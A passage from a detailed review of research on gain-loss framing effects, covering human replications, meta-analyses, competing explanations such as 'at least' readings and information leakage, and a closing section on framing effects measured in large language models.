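The best-known replication was part of the Many Labs project, reported in *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014). Klein and colleagues tested 13 psychological findings on 6,344 people from 36 samples, 25 of them in the United States. All the sites used the same software, and each person read one version of the disease problem. The researchers replaced "the United States" in the text with the country where they were collecting the data, and dropped the word "Asian".

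They reported the result as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. For a choice between two options, a framing gap is easier to picture. If the two groups are the same size and people overall choose each option about half the time, then

framing gap ≈ d / √(d² + 4).

The Many Labs estimate was d = 0.60, or a gap of about 29 percentage points, compared with d = 1.13 and a gap of 50 points in the original experiment. The confidence intervals don't overlap, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the difference. Part of the reason may be that a first result is more likely to become famous when it happens to be unusually strong.

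The effect was statistically significant in the expected direction in 31 of the 36 samples and in the opposite direction in none. The estimates varied between sites no more than chance would produce, and they did not differ detectably between online and laboratory samples or between the United States and other countries. This is good evidence that the effect isn't limited to one kind of student in one kind of classroom, but weaker evidence that it is equally large everywhere. An average site had about 88 people per wording, so the standard error of the gap between wordings at that site was about 7 percentage points, and modest differences between countries could easily have gone unnoticed.

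A much larger survey did find that the size of the framing effect varied substantially between countries. In *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic*, Rachev, Han and colleagues (2021) analysed answers from 88,181 people in 47 countries, whom an international team had recruited through social media between March and May 2020. Each person again saw one wording. The odds of choosing the sure program were about 3.5 times as high under the gain wording as under the loss wording, a gap of about 30 percentage points if choices split evenly overall. National income per person did not clearly predict the size of the effect.

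Rachev and colleagues had expected the pandemic to make people more sensitive to the wording, on the theory that anxious people pay more attention to cues in their surroundings. They estimated d at 0.69 and concluded that the effect was larger than in Many Labs. This increase is less convincing than it looks, because they converted an odds ratio into d, which gives a higher value for the same percentages than the chi-square conversion that the Many Labs figure matches. In percentage points, the two framing effects are nearly the same size. The reported increase also appeared only among women. Respondents who reported more stress or more worry about the virus showed a larger framing effect, but these associations were tiny, with coefficients of 0.04 and 0.08, compared with 1.24 for the wording itself.

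Im and Chen (2022), in *To save or lose?*, used data from the same survey, with 102,830 people in 49 countries, and found nearly the same overall effect. They checked the result with a different selection of participants, but their study isn't a second replication.

In 2026, DeKay followed up *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions* (DeKay and Dou, 2024) with an experiment on 1,697 people, a sample that closely matched the US census. The framing effect persisted even among people who read complete and matching descriptions of the options.

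### Pooling hundreds of experiments

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one estimate. For framing, that estimate depends heavily on which studies are included, because researchers use the word "framing" for several different things. In communication research, a frame often emphasizes one consideration over another, for example by presenting aid to the poor as a humanitarian act or as government spending. These frames give people different reasons, so description invariance doesn't require their responses to match. Kühberger (2023), in *A Systematic Review of Risky-Choice Framing Effects*, cites a count of 380 framing papers published between 1997 and 2007. About 60% used such emphasis frames, and only about 20% used equivalent descriptions.

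Kühberger's 1998 meta-analysis covered more than 100 studies, with over 200 effects and about 30,000 participants. The average effect was d = 0.31, a gap of about 15 points. Twenty years later, he and Steiger repeated and extended the analysis, this time correcting for publication bias, and estimated the effect at d = 0.52, or about 25 points. A separate set of studies published in 2016 gave d = 0.56.

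Publication bias arises when studies that find no effect go unpublished, so correcting for it normally lowers an estimate. Here the estimate instead rose from 0.31 to 0.52, and Kühberger infers that framing research has no publication bias. The rise is weak evidence on its own, because the later analysis also extended the earlier one and researchers still disagree about the strengths and weaknesses of the different correction methods. Many Labs is better evidence, because the researchers reported every sample regardless of its result, and their estimate is no smaller than the corrected one.

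A 1999 meta-analysis by Kühberger and colleagues covered more than 40 studies of problems built like the disease problem. In these studies, 63% of people chose the sure option under gain wording and 41% did under loss wording. In 2022 DeKay and colleagues generated many small variants of the problem, involving human lives, money, animals or crops. They multiplied the amounts by factors from 0.1 to 10, used 13 different probabilities, and changed the order and layout of the options. The framing effect held up across almost all of these changes and averaged about 26 points.

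| Evidence | Framing gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Original disease problem, 307 students | 50 |
| More than 40 similar studies, pooled in 1999 | 22 |
| Klein and colleagues, 36 samples | about 29, converted from d |
| Rachev and colleagues, 47 countries | about 30, converted from an odds ratio |
| DeKay and colleagues, many variants | about 26 |

The size of the framing effect depends on the design of the study. Kühberger reports that he and Steiger found an effect in every design they compared, ranging from d = 0.16 to d = 0.91 (about 8 to 41 points). The designs differed in subject matter, in how the experimenters introduced risk, and in whether each person saw one wording or both.

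The 1992 version of prospect theory gives extra weight to small probabilities, so it predicts that the usual pattern will reverse when the gamble is a long shot, with people gambling for gains and playing safe with losses. The 1999 meta-analysis found no such reversal. This is a problem for the theory's account of probability weights but not for the claim that people violate invariance, since choices still changed with the wording.

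In a hypothetical example from Kühberger, 30 people read each wording, and 10 choose the sure option under gain wording but only 3 under loss wording. The difference between the groups is statistically significant. But two thirds of the gain group took the gamble, contrary to prospect theory's prediction that people avoid risk with gains. Some researchers would report a framing effect, and others would say that the gain half of the prediction had failed. The result counts as a violation of description invariance, for which only the comparison between the groups matters, even though the majority chose the gamble under both wordings.

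He also points out that prospect theory by itself doesn't predict percentages. Taken literally, with the same curves for everybody, it implies that 100% of people choose the sure option for gains and 100% choose the gamble for losses. Expected utility theory has the same gap, because it doesn't specify how often people make mistakes or how much their tastes differ. Significance tests usually check whether choices depart from an even split, and a test against 100% would reject prospect theory just as firmly. In 2023 Huizenga and colleagues formalized four models of the effect and tested their predictions against each other. Most people fitted a hybrid of ideas from different models.

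### Attributes, messages and moral judgments

In 1998 the psychologists Levin, Schneider and Gaeth proposed a well-known classification of framing problems. Besides risky-choice and attribute framing, it includes goal framing, where a message describes either the benefits of doing something or the disadvantages of not doing it.

A common example of attribute framing is ground beef, since a shop can label the same beef as 80% lean or 20% fat. Prospect theory's explanation of the disease problem doesn't apply here because the shopper isn't choosing between a safe and a risky option. Most researchers favor the simpler explanation that "lean" brings good things to mind and "fat" brings bad ones. The effect gets smaller or disappears when people can try the product as well as read about it.

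Kühberger considers attribute framing reliable but knew of no meta-analysis that gave its overall size. The closest was a 2021 analysis of 76 effects from 25 studies on framing and food. Its average effect of d = 0.47 is close to the risky-choice figure, but the wording had a strong effect on people's attitudes to the food (0.82) and almost no effect on what they intended to do (0.05). An experiment that measures only ratings could therefore overstate how much the wording would affect a purchase.

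Attribute framing is in one respect a cleaner test of invariance than the disease problem. A reader who knows that the beef is 80% lean needs only one subtraction to get "20% fat", whereas the disease problem requires the reader to restate both options. The drawback is that ratings can change without changing choices. Someone might give the beef a 7 with one label and a 6 with the other but buy it either way.

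Goal framing has much weaker support. Earlier meta-analyses of persuasive messages found an effect of about d = 0.10, and later ones gave mixed results. A 2021 review of 24 randomized trials on cancer found that loss-framed messages improved detection behavior somewhat in the short run but did not change attitudes or intentions. These results provide little evidence about invariance, because "screening can find a tumor early" and "without screening a tumor can go unnoticed" describe the consequences of two different acts, and a message about one may leave out information about the other.

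Framing also affects moral judgments. In *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, McDonald and colleagues (2021) pooled 146 experiments from 109 articles, with 49,564 participants, that described moral problems in positive or negative terms, such as lives saved or lives lost. The average effect in between-subject designs was d = 0.50, close to the estimates for risky choices. Unlike Steiger and Kühberger, they found signs of publication bias, and correcting for it reduced the estimate. The size of the effect matters to philosophers who hold that some moral judgments are self-evident or need no further support, because a judgment that depends on the choice between "saved" and "lost" is poor evidence about the act itself.

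### Who reverses, and whether thinking helps

Nearly all these estimates compare groups, so they only set limits on how many individuals are inconsistent. The 1999 figures of 63% and 41% imply that between 22% and 96% of people are inconsistent, if each person has one settled answer to each wording. Each participant in the original experiment saw only one version, so the percentages don't show who would have switched, although Kühberger describes about 75% of participants as showing the effect and the remaining 25% as not showing it. A within-subject design can count the people who switch, but some may answer consistently only because they recognize the second version.

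Recognition can also affect studies in which each person sees only one version, because the disease problem is now famous. Rachev and colleagues asked people whether they had recognized it. The framing effect was smaller among the roughly 6,900 who said yes than among the roughly 69,400 who said no. Those who recognized the problem may have had more training in psychology or differed in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of knowing it.

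Tversky and Kahneman compared framing effects to visual illusions, and whether careful thought removes the effects bears on that comparison. Psychologists such as Stanovich and West distinguish fast, intuitive thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. If framing effects come from intuitive thinking, they should be larger when people are under time pressure and smaller when people are made to deliberate. Kühberger cites experiments that found both patterns.

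There is only poor evidence that people who habitually think things through are less affected by framing. Researchers have used questionnaires on how much people enjoy thinking, how open-minded they are, and how far they trust their intuition. A few studies found a connection with framing, but Kühberger agrees with a 2023 paper by Wyszynski and Diederich that there is no consistent relationship. Skill with numbers also makes little difference.

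These findings are compatible if thinking helps only when it leads a person to produce the other description. Someone who reads "200 people will be saved" can think for a long time about saving them without asking what happens to the other 400. The questionnaires may also be poor measures of how people think when they face a particular problem.

### Pay contracts

Someone who answers the disease problem inconsistently loses nothing by it. Pay contracts let researchers study framing with real stakes. Suppose that a worker who produces q units earns $1 for each. An employer can instead offer $B for producing B units and subtract $1 for every unit short of that target. As long as the worker doesn't exceed the target, the pay under the second contract is

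B − (B − q) = q,

which is the same as under the first. A worker who cares only about money and effort should work equally hard under both. If losses count for more than gains, the worker should try harder under the second contract, because each missing unit now feels like a loss.

Ferraro and Tracy (2022), in *A reassessment of the potential for loss-framed incentive contracts to increase productivity*, examined 134 publications and kept 20, which contained 26 experiments with random assignment and equivalent contracts. The tasks included a five-minute encryption exercise and a school year of teaching, and some of the experiments took place in factories and car dealerships. People produced more under the loss wording in 21 of the 26 experiments. Their precision-weighted estimate of the average increase in productivity was 0.16 standard deviations.

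This average combines an increase of 0.33 standard deviations in laboratory experiments with an increase of 0.02, almost zero, in field experiments. Ferraro and Tracy think that the laboratory figure is too high. Estimates from small experiments vary widely, and if only the large positive estimates are published, their average exaggerates the effect. To adjust for this, they used trim-and-fill, a method that uses any lopsidedness in the results of small studies to add stand-ins for studies that seem to be missing. The adjusted laboratory estimate was 0.02, the same as the field estimate.

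The adjustment assumes that missing studies caused the lopsided spread, but small studies can have larger effects for other reasons. The experiments also differed in duration. Most laboratory tasks took minutes or a few hours, while many of the experiments in workplaces and schools ran for weeks or months. A framing effect that wears off as people get used to a contract would produce the same gap between laboratory and field. Ferraro and Tracy list this as a possible reason employers rarely use loss-framed contracts, but did not test it.

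Even a large effect in the field would be weaker evidence against description invariance than an effect in a short written problem, because the two contracts can differ in more than wording. If the employer pays the $B in advance, the worker has the money earlier and can spend it. Trust matters too, since under one contract the worker relies on the employer to pay a bonus later, and under the other the worker might hope that the employer won't bother to take the money back. The target can also convey information, because a worker who hears that the full bonus requires 100 units may infer that 100 is normal. More than half of the experiments changed only the wording and paid nothing in advance. Their estimates did not differ detectably from the others, so early payment probably isn't the main cause of whatever effect there is. The effects of trust and of information from the target are harder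 to rule out.

A result near zero is also ambiguous, because the wording didn't change average output but some workers may have had little room to change theirs. Earlier researchers had suggested that a loss-framed contract has no effect when the target is out of reach or the task requires special knowledge.

Ferraro and Tracy also ran a laboratory experiment in which each person worked under both contracts in random order and then chose one. The loss wording raised productivity by 0.12 standard deviations, about two fifths of the average effect in earlier laboratory studies. Three out of four people chose the gain-framed contract, one in five chose the loss-framed one, and around 5% were indifferent.

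The increase in productivity came entirely from the people who chose the loss-framed contract. They had produced less than the others under the gain wording, and the loss wording only raised their output to the others' average. Some of them may have wanted the threat of a loss to make themselves work, which would be a sensible reason to prefer that contract even with identical pay. The majority, who preferred the gain-framed contract, may have disliked the prospect of deductions. Either way, people who had tried both contracts treated them as different, although the same output earned the same money.

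## Do the two descriptions say the same thing?

Tversky and Kahneman's argument depends on readers taking both versions of a problem to describe the same outcomes. Critics have argued that readers don't take the numbers as exact, that the description of the sure option gives only part of its outcome, and that a speaker's choice of words carries information. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argues, more radically, that a person can know two descriptions are equivalent and still rationally value them differently.

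### "At least 200"

The two descriptions are usually considered equivalent because of a simple subtraction. If 600 people are at risk and 200 live, then 400 die. The psychologist David Mandel challenged this argument with a set of experiments in 2014. Mandel (2015) summarizes the challenge in *Communicating numeric quantities in context* and calls the subtraction "proof by arithmetic". It works only if readers take the numbers as exact, and people often use number words more loosely. For example, someone who says she has $20 for a taxi hasn't lied if she has $25.

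Let s be the number of people the sure program saves. If readers silently add "at least" to the numbers, then:

- "200 people will be saved" means 200 ≤ s ≤ 600;
- "400 people will die" means 0 ≤ s ≤ 200.

The two ranges overlap only at 200. The gamble saves 200 people on average under either wording, because its description accounts for all 600 people in either outcome. Someone who just wants to save as many lives as possible therefore has a reason to choose the sure program under gain wording and the gamble under loss wording. Tversky and Kahneman found this pattern, which can arise without a change of reference point.

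Mandel asked people to choose between two plans for 600 people in a war zone, and then asked what they had taken "200" or "400" to mean. Under the usual wording, 64% answered "at least", 30% "exactly" and 6% "at most". The framing effect appeared only among those who answered "at least". Seventy-six percent of people had chosen the option that was better according to their own readings of both.

This result is less convincing because people reported their reading right after they chose. Claus and Walch (2024) point out in *Numeral Modification and Framing Effects* that people may have picked a reading that justified their choice. In a 2022 experiment, Claus put unrelated tasks between the choice and the question about meaning. 79% said they had read the numbers as exact, and the framing effect appeared both in this group and among the other participants. The disease problem also introduces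 its outcomes as "exact scientific estimates", which should discourage a loose reading.

But readers adjust their interpretation to the context. When Mandel added that only 200 doses of vaccine were available, 71% read "200 will be saved" as "at most 200" and 64% read "400 will die" as "at least 400". Under both readings, no more than 200 people are saved, so the two descriptions were equivalent again for these readers. An earlier study by Jou and colleagues found no framing effect when the problem included this explanation. That fits Mandel's account, but the explanation also makes it easier to work out what happens to the other 400 people, which could also remove the framing effect.

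A more direct test adds the word "exactly" to the text. In Mandel's second experiment, 58% chose the sure program under the original gain wording and 26% under the original loss wording, a gap of 32 points. With "exactly", the figures were 59% and 43%, a gap of 16 points. But each group had only about 38 people, so the standard error of the 16-point gap is about 11 points. The reduction from 32 to 16 was not statistically significant.

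Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013) repeated Mandel's experiment online with about 98 people per group. In *Exactly*, their blog post about his paper, they reported a strong framing effect with "exactly" in the text. Their colleague Uri Simonsohn already used "exactly" in the version he gave his class each year. Among 250 students over two years, 63% chose the sure program under gain wording and 25% did under loss wording. Mandel welcomed the replication and published a longer reply on his website. In 2015 he still held that most readers don't interpret the numbers as researchers assume.

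Claus and Walch ran their study in German and got the same result as Simmons and Nelson. They gave 52 students both versions of the war-zone problem, separated by word puzzles, with *genau* ("exactly") before each number and probability. The students chose the sure plan 52% of the time under gain wording and 35% under loss wording. The same students also decided whether to give more money to a research team. They approved the request 92% of the time when told that exactly 30 of the team's last 50 projects had been successful, and 65% of the time when told that exactly 20 of the 50 had been unsuccessful. Because the wording specified exact numbers, a loose reading of them can't easily explain either difference.

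Claus and Walch then compared two phrases that set the same maximum, "up to" and "at most". If readers cared only about the range of possible numbers, both phrases should reverse the usual effect, since a maximum of 200 saved is worse than a maximum of 400 dead. Only "at most" reversed it, with 42% choosing the sure plan under gain wording and 56% under loss wording. With "up to", 59% chose it under gain wording and 45% under loss wording, which is the usual direction. Readers' estimates of the lowest and highest possible numbers did not differ between the phrases. Claus and Walch suggest that "at most 200 will be saved" draws attention to the people who won't be saved. The difference between the phrases only just reached statistical significance, but they found a similar difference with the research team.

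### The missing half of the sure option

The sure program's description mentions either the 200 who live or the 400 who die, while the gamble's description gives both its good and bad outcomes. The original problem therefore changes both the wording, from "saved" to "die", and which part of the sure outcome people read about.

DeKay and Dou separated these changes by describing each option with its good part, its bad part or both, which gives nine pairs of options under each wording. They call a comparison matched if the gain and loss versions include the same parts. In their samples of 906 online participants and 521 students, the framing effect could be reversed, absent or much larger than usual, depending on which versions they compared. They also found an effect when both options were fully described, but only 97 people took part in that comparison, and earlier studies had usually found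 no effect.

DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, therefore assigned 477 of his 1,697 participants to the complete versions. Under gain wording, the sure option said how many people would be saved and how many would not be saved. Under loss wording, it said how many would not die and how many would die. Each person made four choices under the same wording, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. The results for four of the comparisons were:

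| Descriptions | Chose sure option, gain wording | Chose sure option, loss wording | Framing gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual: half of the sure option, all of the gamble | 76% | 52% | 24 |
| Both options complete | 75% | 65% | 10 |
| Usual sure option, gamble without its zero outcome | 63% | 70% | −7 |
| Usual sure option, gamble with only its zero outcome | 89% | 18% | 71 |

Completing the descriptions reduced the gap from 24 points to 10. The remaining gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The odds of choosing the gamble were 1.84 times as high under loss wording, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.3 to 2.5. The effect was significant in three of the four scenarios, and it appeared whether the sure option came first or second. Seven of the nine matched comparisons showed a significant framing effect.

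Mandel and several others found no framing effect when the options were described completely. Most of these studies had fewer than 100 people in this comparison. With 50 people per wording, the standard error of the gap between wordings is about 9 percentage points, so a study of that size would usually fail to detect a true gap of 10 points.

Complete descriptions also solve most of the problem with number words. If at least 200 of 600 people are saved and at least 400 are not, the numbers must be exactly 200 and 400, because the two minimums add up to 600. Readers seem to notice this. When Mandel completed the sure option, the share who read its number as "at least" fell from 64% to 24%.

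DeKay explains the remaining gap with a version of the explicated valence account, which Tombu and Mandel proposed in 2015. In this account, a description scores +1 if it states only the good part of an option, −1 if it states only the bad part, and 0 if it states both. People then lean toward the option with the higher score. Two fully described options both score 0 under either wording, so there should be no framing effect.

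DeKay's change was to let a negated statement count for less. "400 people will not be saved" sounds milder than "no people will be saved", and his data put its score at −0.23 instead of −1. The complete sure option then scores

(1 − 0.23)/2 ≈ 0.39

under gain wording and −0.39 under loss wording, while the gamble stays at 0. This predicts a framing effect about 39% as large as the usual one, and the observed ratio is 10/24, or about 42%. DeKay had not planned this version of the theory in advance, and he estimated the score from the same data. It did also fit the two earlier samples.

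If DeKay is right, the remaining effect comes from how mild or severe the words sound, not from any difference in outcomes. The original story leaves little room for the objection that people who are "not saved" might survive anyway, because without a program the disease is expected to kill all 600.

### Fuzzy-trace theory and truncated gambles

The psychologists Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd explain framing effects with fuzzy-trace theory, which holds that people take in the exact figures but rely mostly on the gist, a rough summary of what the options mean. Under gain wording, the gist of the sure program is "some people will be saved", and the gist of the gamble is "some people will be saved or no people will be saved". Saving some is better than saving none, so people choose the sure program. Under loss wording, the sure program means that some people die, and the gamble means that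 some die or none die. It is better that none die, so people choose the gamble.

On this account, the gamble's zero outcome does the work. Prospect theory gives it no role, as Zhou and colleagues explain in *Risky choice framing with various problem descriptions* (2021). Under gain wording, the value of the gamble is

π(1/3)v(600) + π(2/3)v(0) = π(1/3)v(600),

because v(0) = 0. Deleting the words "a 2/3 probability that no people will be saved" should therefore make no difference. Fuzzy-trace theory predicts that deleting them will remove the framing effect, and that deleting the other half of the gamble, so that only the zero outcome remains, will make the effect larger.

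Reyna and Brainerd began testing these truncated gambles in 1991, and later experiments have typically confirmed both predictions. DeKay's figures in the table above are also consistent with them. The usual gap of 24 points reversed slightly when the zero outcome was omitted and grew to 71 points when only the zero outcome was given.

The disappearance of the framing effect is harder for prospect theory to explain than the larger gap. The larger gap fits the theory if people take the truncated gamble literally. A gamble described only as a 2/3 probability that nobody will be saved then has a value of zero, which is worse than saving 200 people, while one described only as a chance that nobody will die also has a value of zero, which is better than 400 deaths. But when the description omits the zero outcome, prospect theory predicts the usual framing effect whether people take the description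 literally or fill in the missing part correctly.

Readers may fill in the missing part of a truncated gamble in different ways. Kühberger and Tanner argued in 2010 that "a 1/3 probability that 600 people will be saved" leaves out how many people will be saved otherwise, so the number could be anything. The truncated gamble is therefore not equivalent to the full one. Experiments with truncated gambles help researchers choose between explanations of framing, but they don't test description invariance.

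These changes also don't single out fuzzy-trace theory, because the explicated valence account predicts them too, and so does the "at least" reading if people apply it to both options. Complete descriptions are harder for fuzzy-trace theory to explain, because "some saved" and "some not saved" favor opposite choices when people compare them with the gamble. All three versions of the theory that DeKay tested predict no framing effect here, but he found a gap of 10 points.

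### What a speaker's choice of words reveals

Even when a description is exact and complete, the speaker's choice of it over an equivalent one can tell the listener something more. In 2003, Craig McKenzie and Jonathan Nelson asked people to describe a 4-ounce cup filled to the 2-ounce line. Speakers tended to call it half full if it had been empty and half empty if it had been full. In separate experiments, listeners drew the matching conclusions, inferring for example that a cup described as half empty used to be full. The starting point also influenced whether speakers described a treatment by the share of patients who survive or the share who die.

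Bayes' rule shows why the listeners' inference is reasonable. Suppose, purely for illustration, that speakers say "half full" 80% of the time when the cup was empty before and 30% of the time when it was full. If both histories are equally likely to begin with, the probability that the cup used to be empty is

- 0.8/(0.8 + 0.3) ≈ 73% after hearing "half full";
- 0.2/(0.2 + 0.7) ≈ 22% after hearing "half empty".

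Both phrases are true of the same cup, but a listener who reasons correctly ends up with different beliefs.

McKenzie and Shlomi Sher called this information leakage. In 2006 they proposed a stricter test, under which two descriptions are "information equivalent" only if a listener can learn nothing relevant from the speaker's choice between them. On this view, people who respond differently to logically equivalent descriptions may be using all the evidence they have. The choice of words can also reveal an opinion. Someone who says a basketball player misses 60% of his shots probably thinks less of him than someone who says he makes 40%.

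This explanation fits attribute framing well. It is hard to judge 30 successes in 50 projects without knowing how other teams do, and the description doesn't include that. A manager who hears about successes can reasonably guess that the rate is above normal or that the speaker thinks well of the team. A shopper can draw a similar conclusion from "80% lean".

The disease problem leaves much less to infer. It gives the number of people who would die without a program, the effects of each program, and the probabilities. The choice of wording gives no further information about the programs, because the experimenters wrote both versions in advance and assigned them without regard to any facts about a disease. People who see only one version may not realize this, so they could understandably take "200 people will be saved" as a hint that the writer favors the sure program, but both versions still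 describe the same two programs.

The cup experiments show that people can draw such inferences, but not that the inferences cause most attribute framing effects. The effects could still come from pleasant associations with words such as "lean". Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by telling people that a coin toss had decided the wording. The effect should then disappear if it depends on the speaker's choice of words, but remain if it comes from associations.

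Information leakage could be used to excuse any inconsistency, since a critic can always suppose that the wording contained a hint. McKenzie and Nelson avoided this by studying speakers separately from listeners. If speakers are no more likely to choose a phrase in one situation than in another, the phrase is not evidence about the situation, and information leakage can't justify a listener's response to it.

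### Bermúdez's defense of rational framing effects

The objections so far deny that the two descriptions give the reader the same information. Bermúdez (2022), in *Rational framing effects*, grants that they can and rejects the requirement itself. His example is Shakespeare's Macbeth, who can become king by killing Duncan. Macbeth prefers bravely taking the throne to doing his duty as a subject, and prefers doing his duty to murdering the king. He also knows that taking the throne and murdering the king are the same act. Writing t for taking the throne, u for doing his duty and k for killing the king, his preferences are

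t ≻ u ≻ k, although t = k.

Macbeth prefers the killing to his duty under one description of the act, and his duty to the killing under another. If preferences had to be the same for every description of an act, his would contradict each other. Bermúdez thinks it can be rational for Macbeth's preference to change with the description, because each description highlights a real feature of the act that gives him a reason, and knowing that both descriptions are true does not remove either reason.

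Bermúdez applies the idea to self-control and to cooperation. Suppose two players each get $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect, and a player who defects alone gets $5 while the other gets nothing. A player who asks "What should I do?" does better by defecting, whatever the other player does, while one who asks "What should we do?" compares totals of $6, $5 and $2, and cooperates. Bermúdez argues that a rational person can consider the game in both ways.

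In his opening section, *Against extensionality*, he complains that the textbook examples of framing are easy cases that "make bad law". He defends only some framing effects, and he doesn't build his case on the disease problem. He treats it as the simplest kind of framing, where the wording primes people to avoid or accept risk. "Saved" and "die" don't give a person two competing reasons the way ambition and loyalty do.

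The journal published 27 commentaries on the article. One line of reply is that Macbeth has conflicting values and hasn't yet settled how to weigh them, so his preferences don't form a cycle. He can prefer a brave act to a dutiful one, other things being equal, and still have no overall preference between killing Duncan and sparing him. The same reply applies to the two players. "I" and "we" stand for different ways of valuing the outcomes, which a theorist can represent with different payoff tables, so the player's choice changes because her values do. On this view, a theory of rational choice needs rules for combining conflicting values. Standard models have none because they assume that people's preferences are already complete.

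Other commentators asked whether people choose their frames rationally. A person's surroundings often limit which descriptions come to mind, and someone else may have arranged those surroundings. This is a serious difficulty for Bermúdez, because Macbeth eventually has to decide whether to kill Duncan. If he acts on whichever description he heard last, Lady Macbeth can decide for him by talking about courage. His divided feelings may be reasonable, but that doesn't show that it is reasonable for his choice to depend on who spoke last.

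### How much of the effect remains

Incomplete descriptions of the options account for the largest measured share of the effect in problems like the disease problem. In DeKay's experiment, completing the descriptions cut the gap from 24 points to 10. Reading the numbers as "at least" probably can't explain much of the remaining 10 points, since complete descriptions leave little doubt about the numbers. Adding only the word "exactly" halved the gap in Mandel's small sample, but with that word included, Simonsohn's students still showed a gap of 38 points and the German students a gap of 17.

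Information leakage could in principle justify an entire attribute framing effect when the speaker knows more than the listener, but the cup experiments don't measure how much of the effect it accounts for. It probably explains little of the effect in the disease problem, and Bermúdez's defense doesn't explain away any of that effect.

The remaining 10-point gap is enough to support Tversky and Kahneman's claim that people violate invariance in a predictable direction, but the violation is much smaller than the original 50-point gap suggested. If each person had one settled answer to each complete description, between 10% and 60% of people would answer the two descriptions differently.

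## Language models in choice experiments

In 2023 the psychologists Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz tested GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, on classic vignettes from cognitive psychology. Its answers showed a framing effect.

Experiments from 2026 cover many more models and repeat each prompt many times, so researchers can separate the effect of wording from random variation. Many models still choose differently when the wording changes, sometimes far more than people do. But some tests that researchers call framing tests don't compare two descriptions of the same problem.

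### Six models and seven information cards

In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) asked whether wording matters less when a model can read more about its options. They collected 11,519 choices from GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3 235B and Llama 4 Maverick. All six had to answer without extended reasoning. Newer models were available when the experiment took place in November 2026. The OpenAI versions, for example, date from July 2024 to April 2025.

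Each scenario put at risk 600 people in an outbreak, $600,000 in a reserve fund, 600 pieces of city equipment in a storm, or 600 hectares of forest in a wildfire. The safe option saved a third for certain, and the gamble saved either everything or nothing. The gamble's chance of success was 1 in 3 for the outbreak and the storm, and between 10% and 50% for the fund and the wildfire.

Chandramouli and Gernand first worded the outbreak and fund scenarios as gains and the storm and wildfire scenarios as losses. They then rewrote each scenario in the opposite wording, so that the topics alone could not explain a difference between gains and losses. Each model answered every version 30 times, each time in a new conversation with the options in random order, for a total of 120 answers per wording.

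In this basic form of the task, the framing gap ranged from 27 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 79 for Llama 4 Maverick, and four of the six models had gaps of 60 points or more. The gap in the original disease problem was 50 points, and the large replications with people found gaps of about 30 points.

As in the standard disease problem, the safe option's description gives only half of its outcome. A further problem is that the outbreak will only "affect" 600 people, whereas in Tversky and Kahneman's story the disease will kill 600 if nobody acts. A reader who learns that 200 people are saved therefore doesn't have to conclude that the other 400 die, but the mirrored version states that they do.

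In the rest of the experiment, a model could ask to read up to two, three or four of seven cards before choosing. The cards were called Cost, Benefits, Timing, Reliability, Worst case, Side effects and Who is affected. Each had one line about each option, and the text was the same under both wordings. The framing gaps, in percentage points, were:

| Model | No cards | 2 cards | 3 cards | 4 cards |
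|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

Every model had a smaller gap with two cards than with none. From two cards to four, the gap shrank further in four models but grew by 8 points in Qwen3 and 30 in GPT-4o-mini. Chandramouli and Gernand had decided before most of the runs to treat a gap as practically small only if its whole 95% confidence interval lay within 10 points of zero. Of the 18 gaps with cards, only GPT-4.1's with four cards and Qwen3's with two met that standard.

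The cards may have narrowed the gap between gain and loss wording in most models without making them less sensitive to wording, because the cards also give reasons to choose the safe option. According to the cards, the gamble takes effect later or at an uncertain time, has worse side effects, and does wider damage if it fails. Only the Benefits card mentions an advantage of the gamble, and the models opened it much less often than the Worst case card. Without cards, the models already chose the safe option 83% to 100% of the time under gain wording, so these reasons could increase safe choices much more under loss wording, which would shrink the gap.

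The cards could also have reduced the gap by completing the descriptions, since complete descriptions reduced it in DeKay's experiment with people, but this can't explain most of the drop in GPT-4.1. Under loss wording, the description of the safe option leaves out what it keeps, which is on the Benefits card. With a limit of two cards, GPT-4.1 opened Benefits in only 12% of runs across all versions of the scenarios, but its gap across the same versions fell from 59 points to 5. The task format may have mattered too, because models answered in two steps with cards and in one step without them.

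When GPT-4o-mini had cards about the reserve fund, it read the same extra information under both wordings. But it chose the safe option in all 90 runs under gain wording and in only 19 of 90 under loss wording.

Once they had cards, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o had gaps of at most 2 points on the four original scenarios. On the mirrored scenarios with two cards, their gaps were 22 and 29 points. Nearly all of these larger gaps came from the outbreak version in which "400 people will die for certain", which closely resembles the famous disease problem. The models may have responded to a familiar problem, to the mention of deaths, or to the extra information that the other 400 people die.

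Chandramouli and Gernand also wrote two paraphrases of each original scenario, keeping the numbers and the gain or loss wording. Without cards, the gap varied between versions by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model. With 60 answers per wording in each version, chance could easily produce a difference of 7 points but is very unlikely to produce one of 50. At least one model must therefore have changed its choices between versions that had the same gain or loss wording.

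The comparison with people is much weaker. In it, 198 Penn State students answered the four original scenarios and could open up to four cards in each. When they opened one card or none, 69% of their choices were safe under gain wording and 49% under loss wording. When they opened two or more, the share of safe choices did not clearly differ between the wordings.

This resembles the pattern in most of the models, but every student answered the outbreak and the fund first, always as gains, and then the storm and the wildfire, always as losses. The wording therefore changed together with the topic and the order. Students also opened fewer cards as they went on, perhaps because they were getting tired. They opened one or none in 28% of the gain decisions and 54% of the loss decisions. Pooling all 792 decisions gives a gap of 11 points. This avoids the problem that students chose how many cards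 to read, but topic or order could still explain some or all of the gap.

### A loss frame that contains real losses

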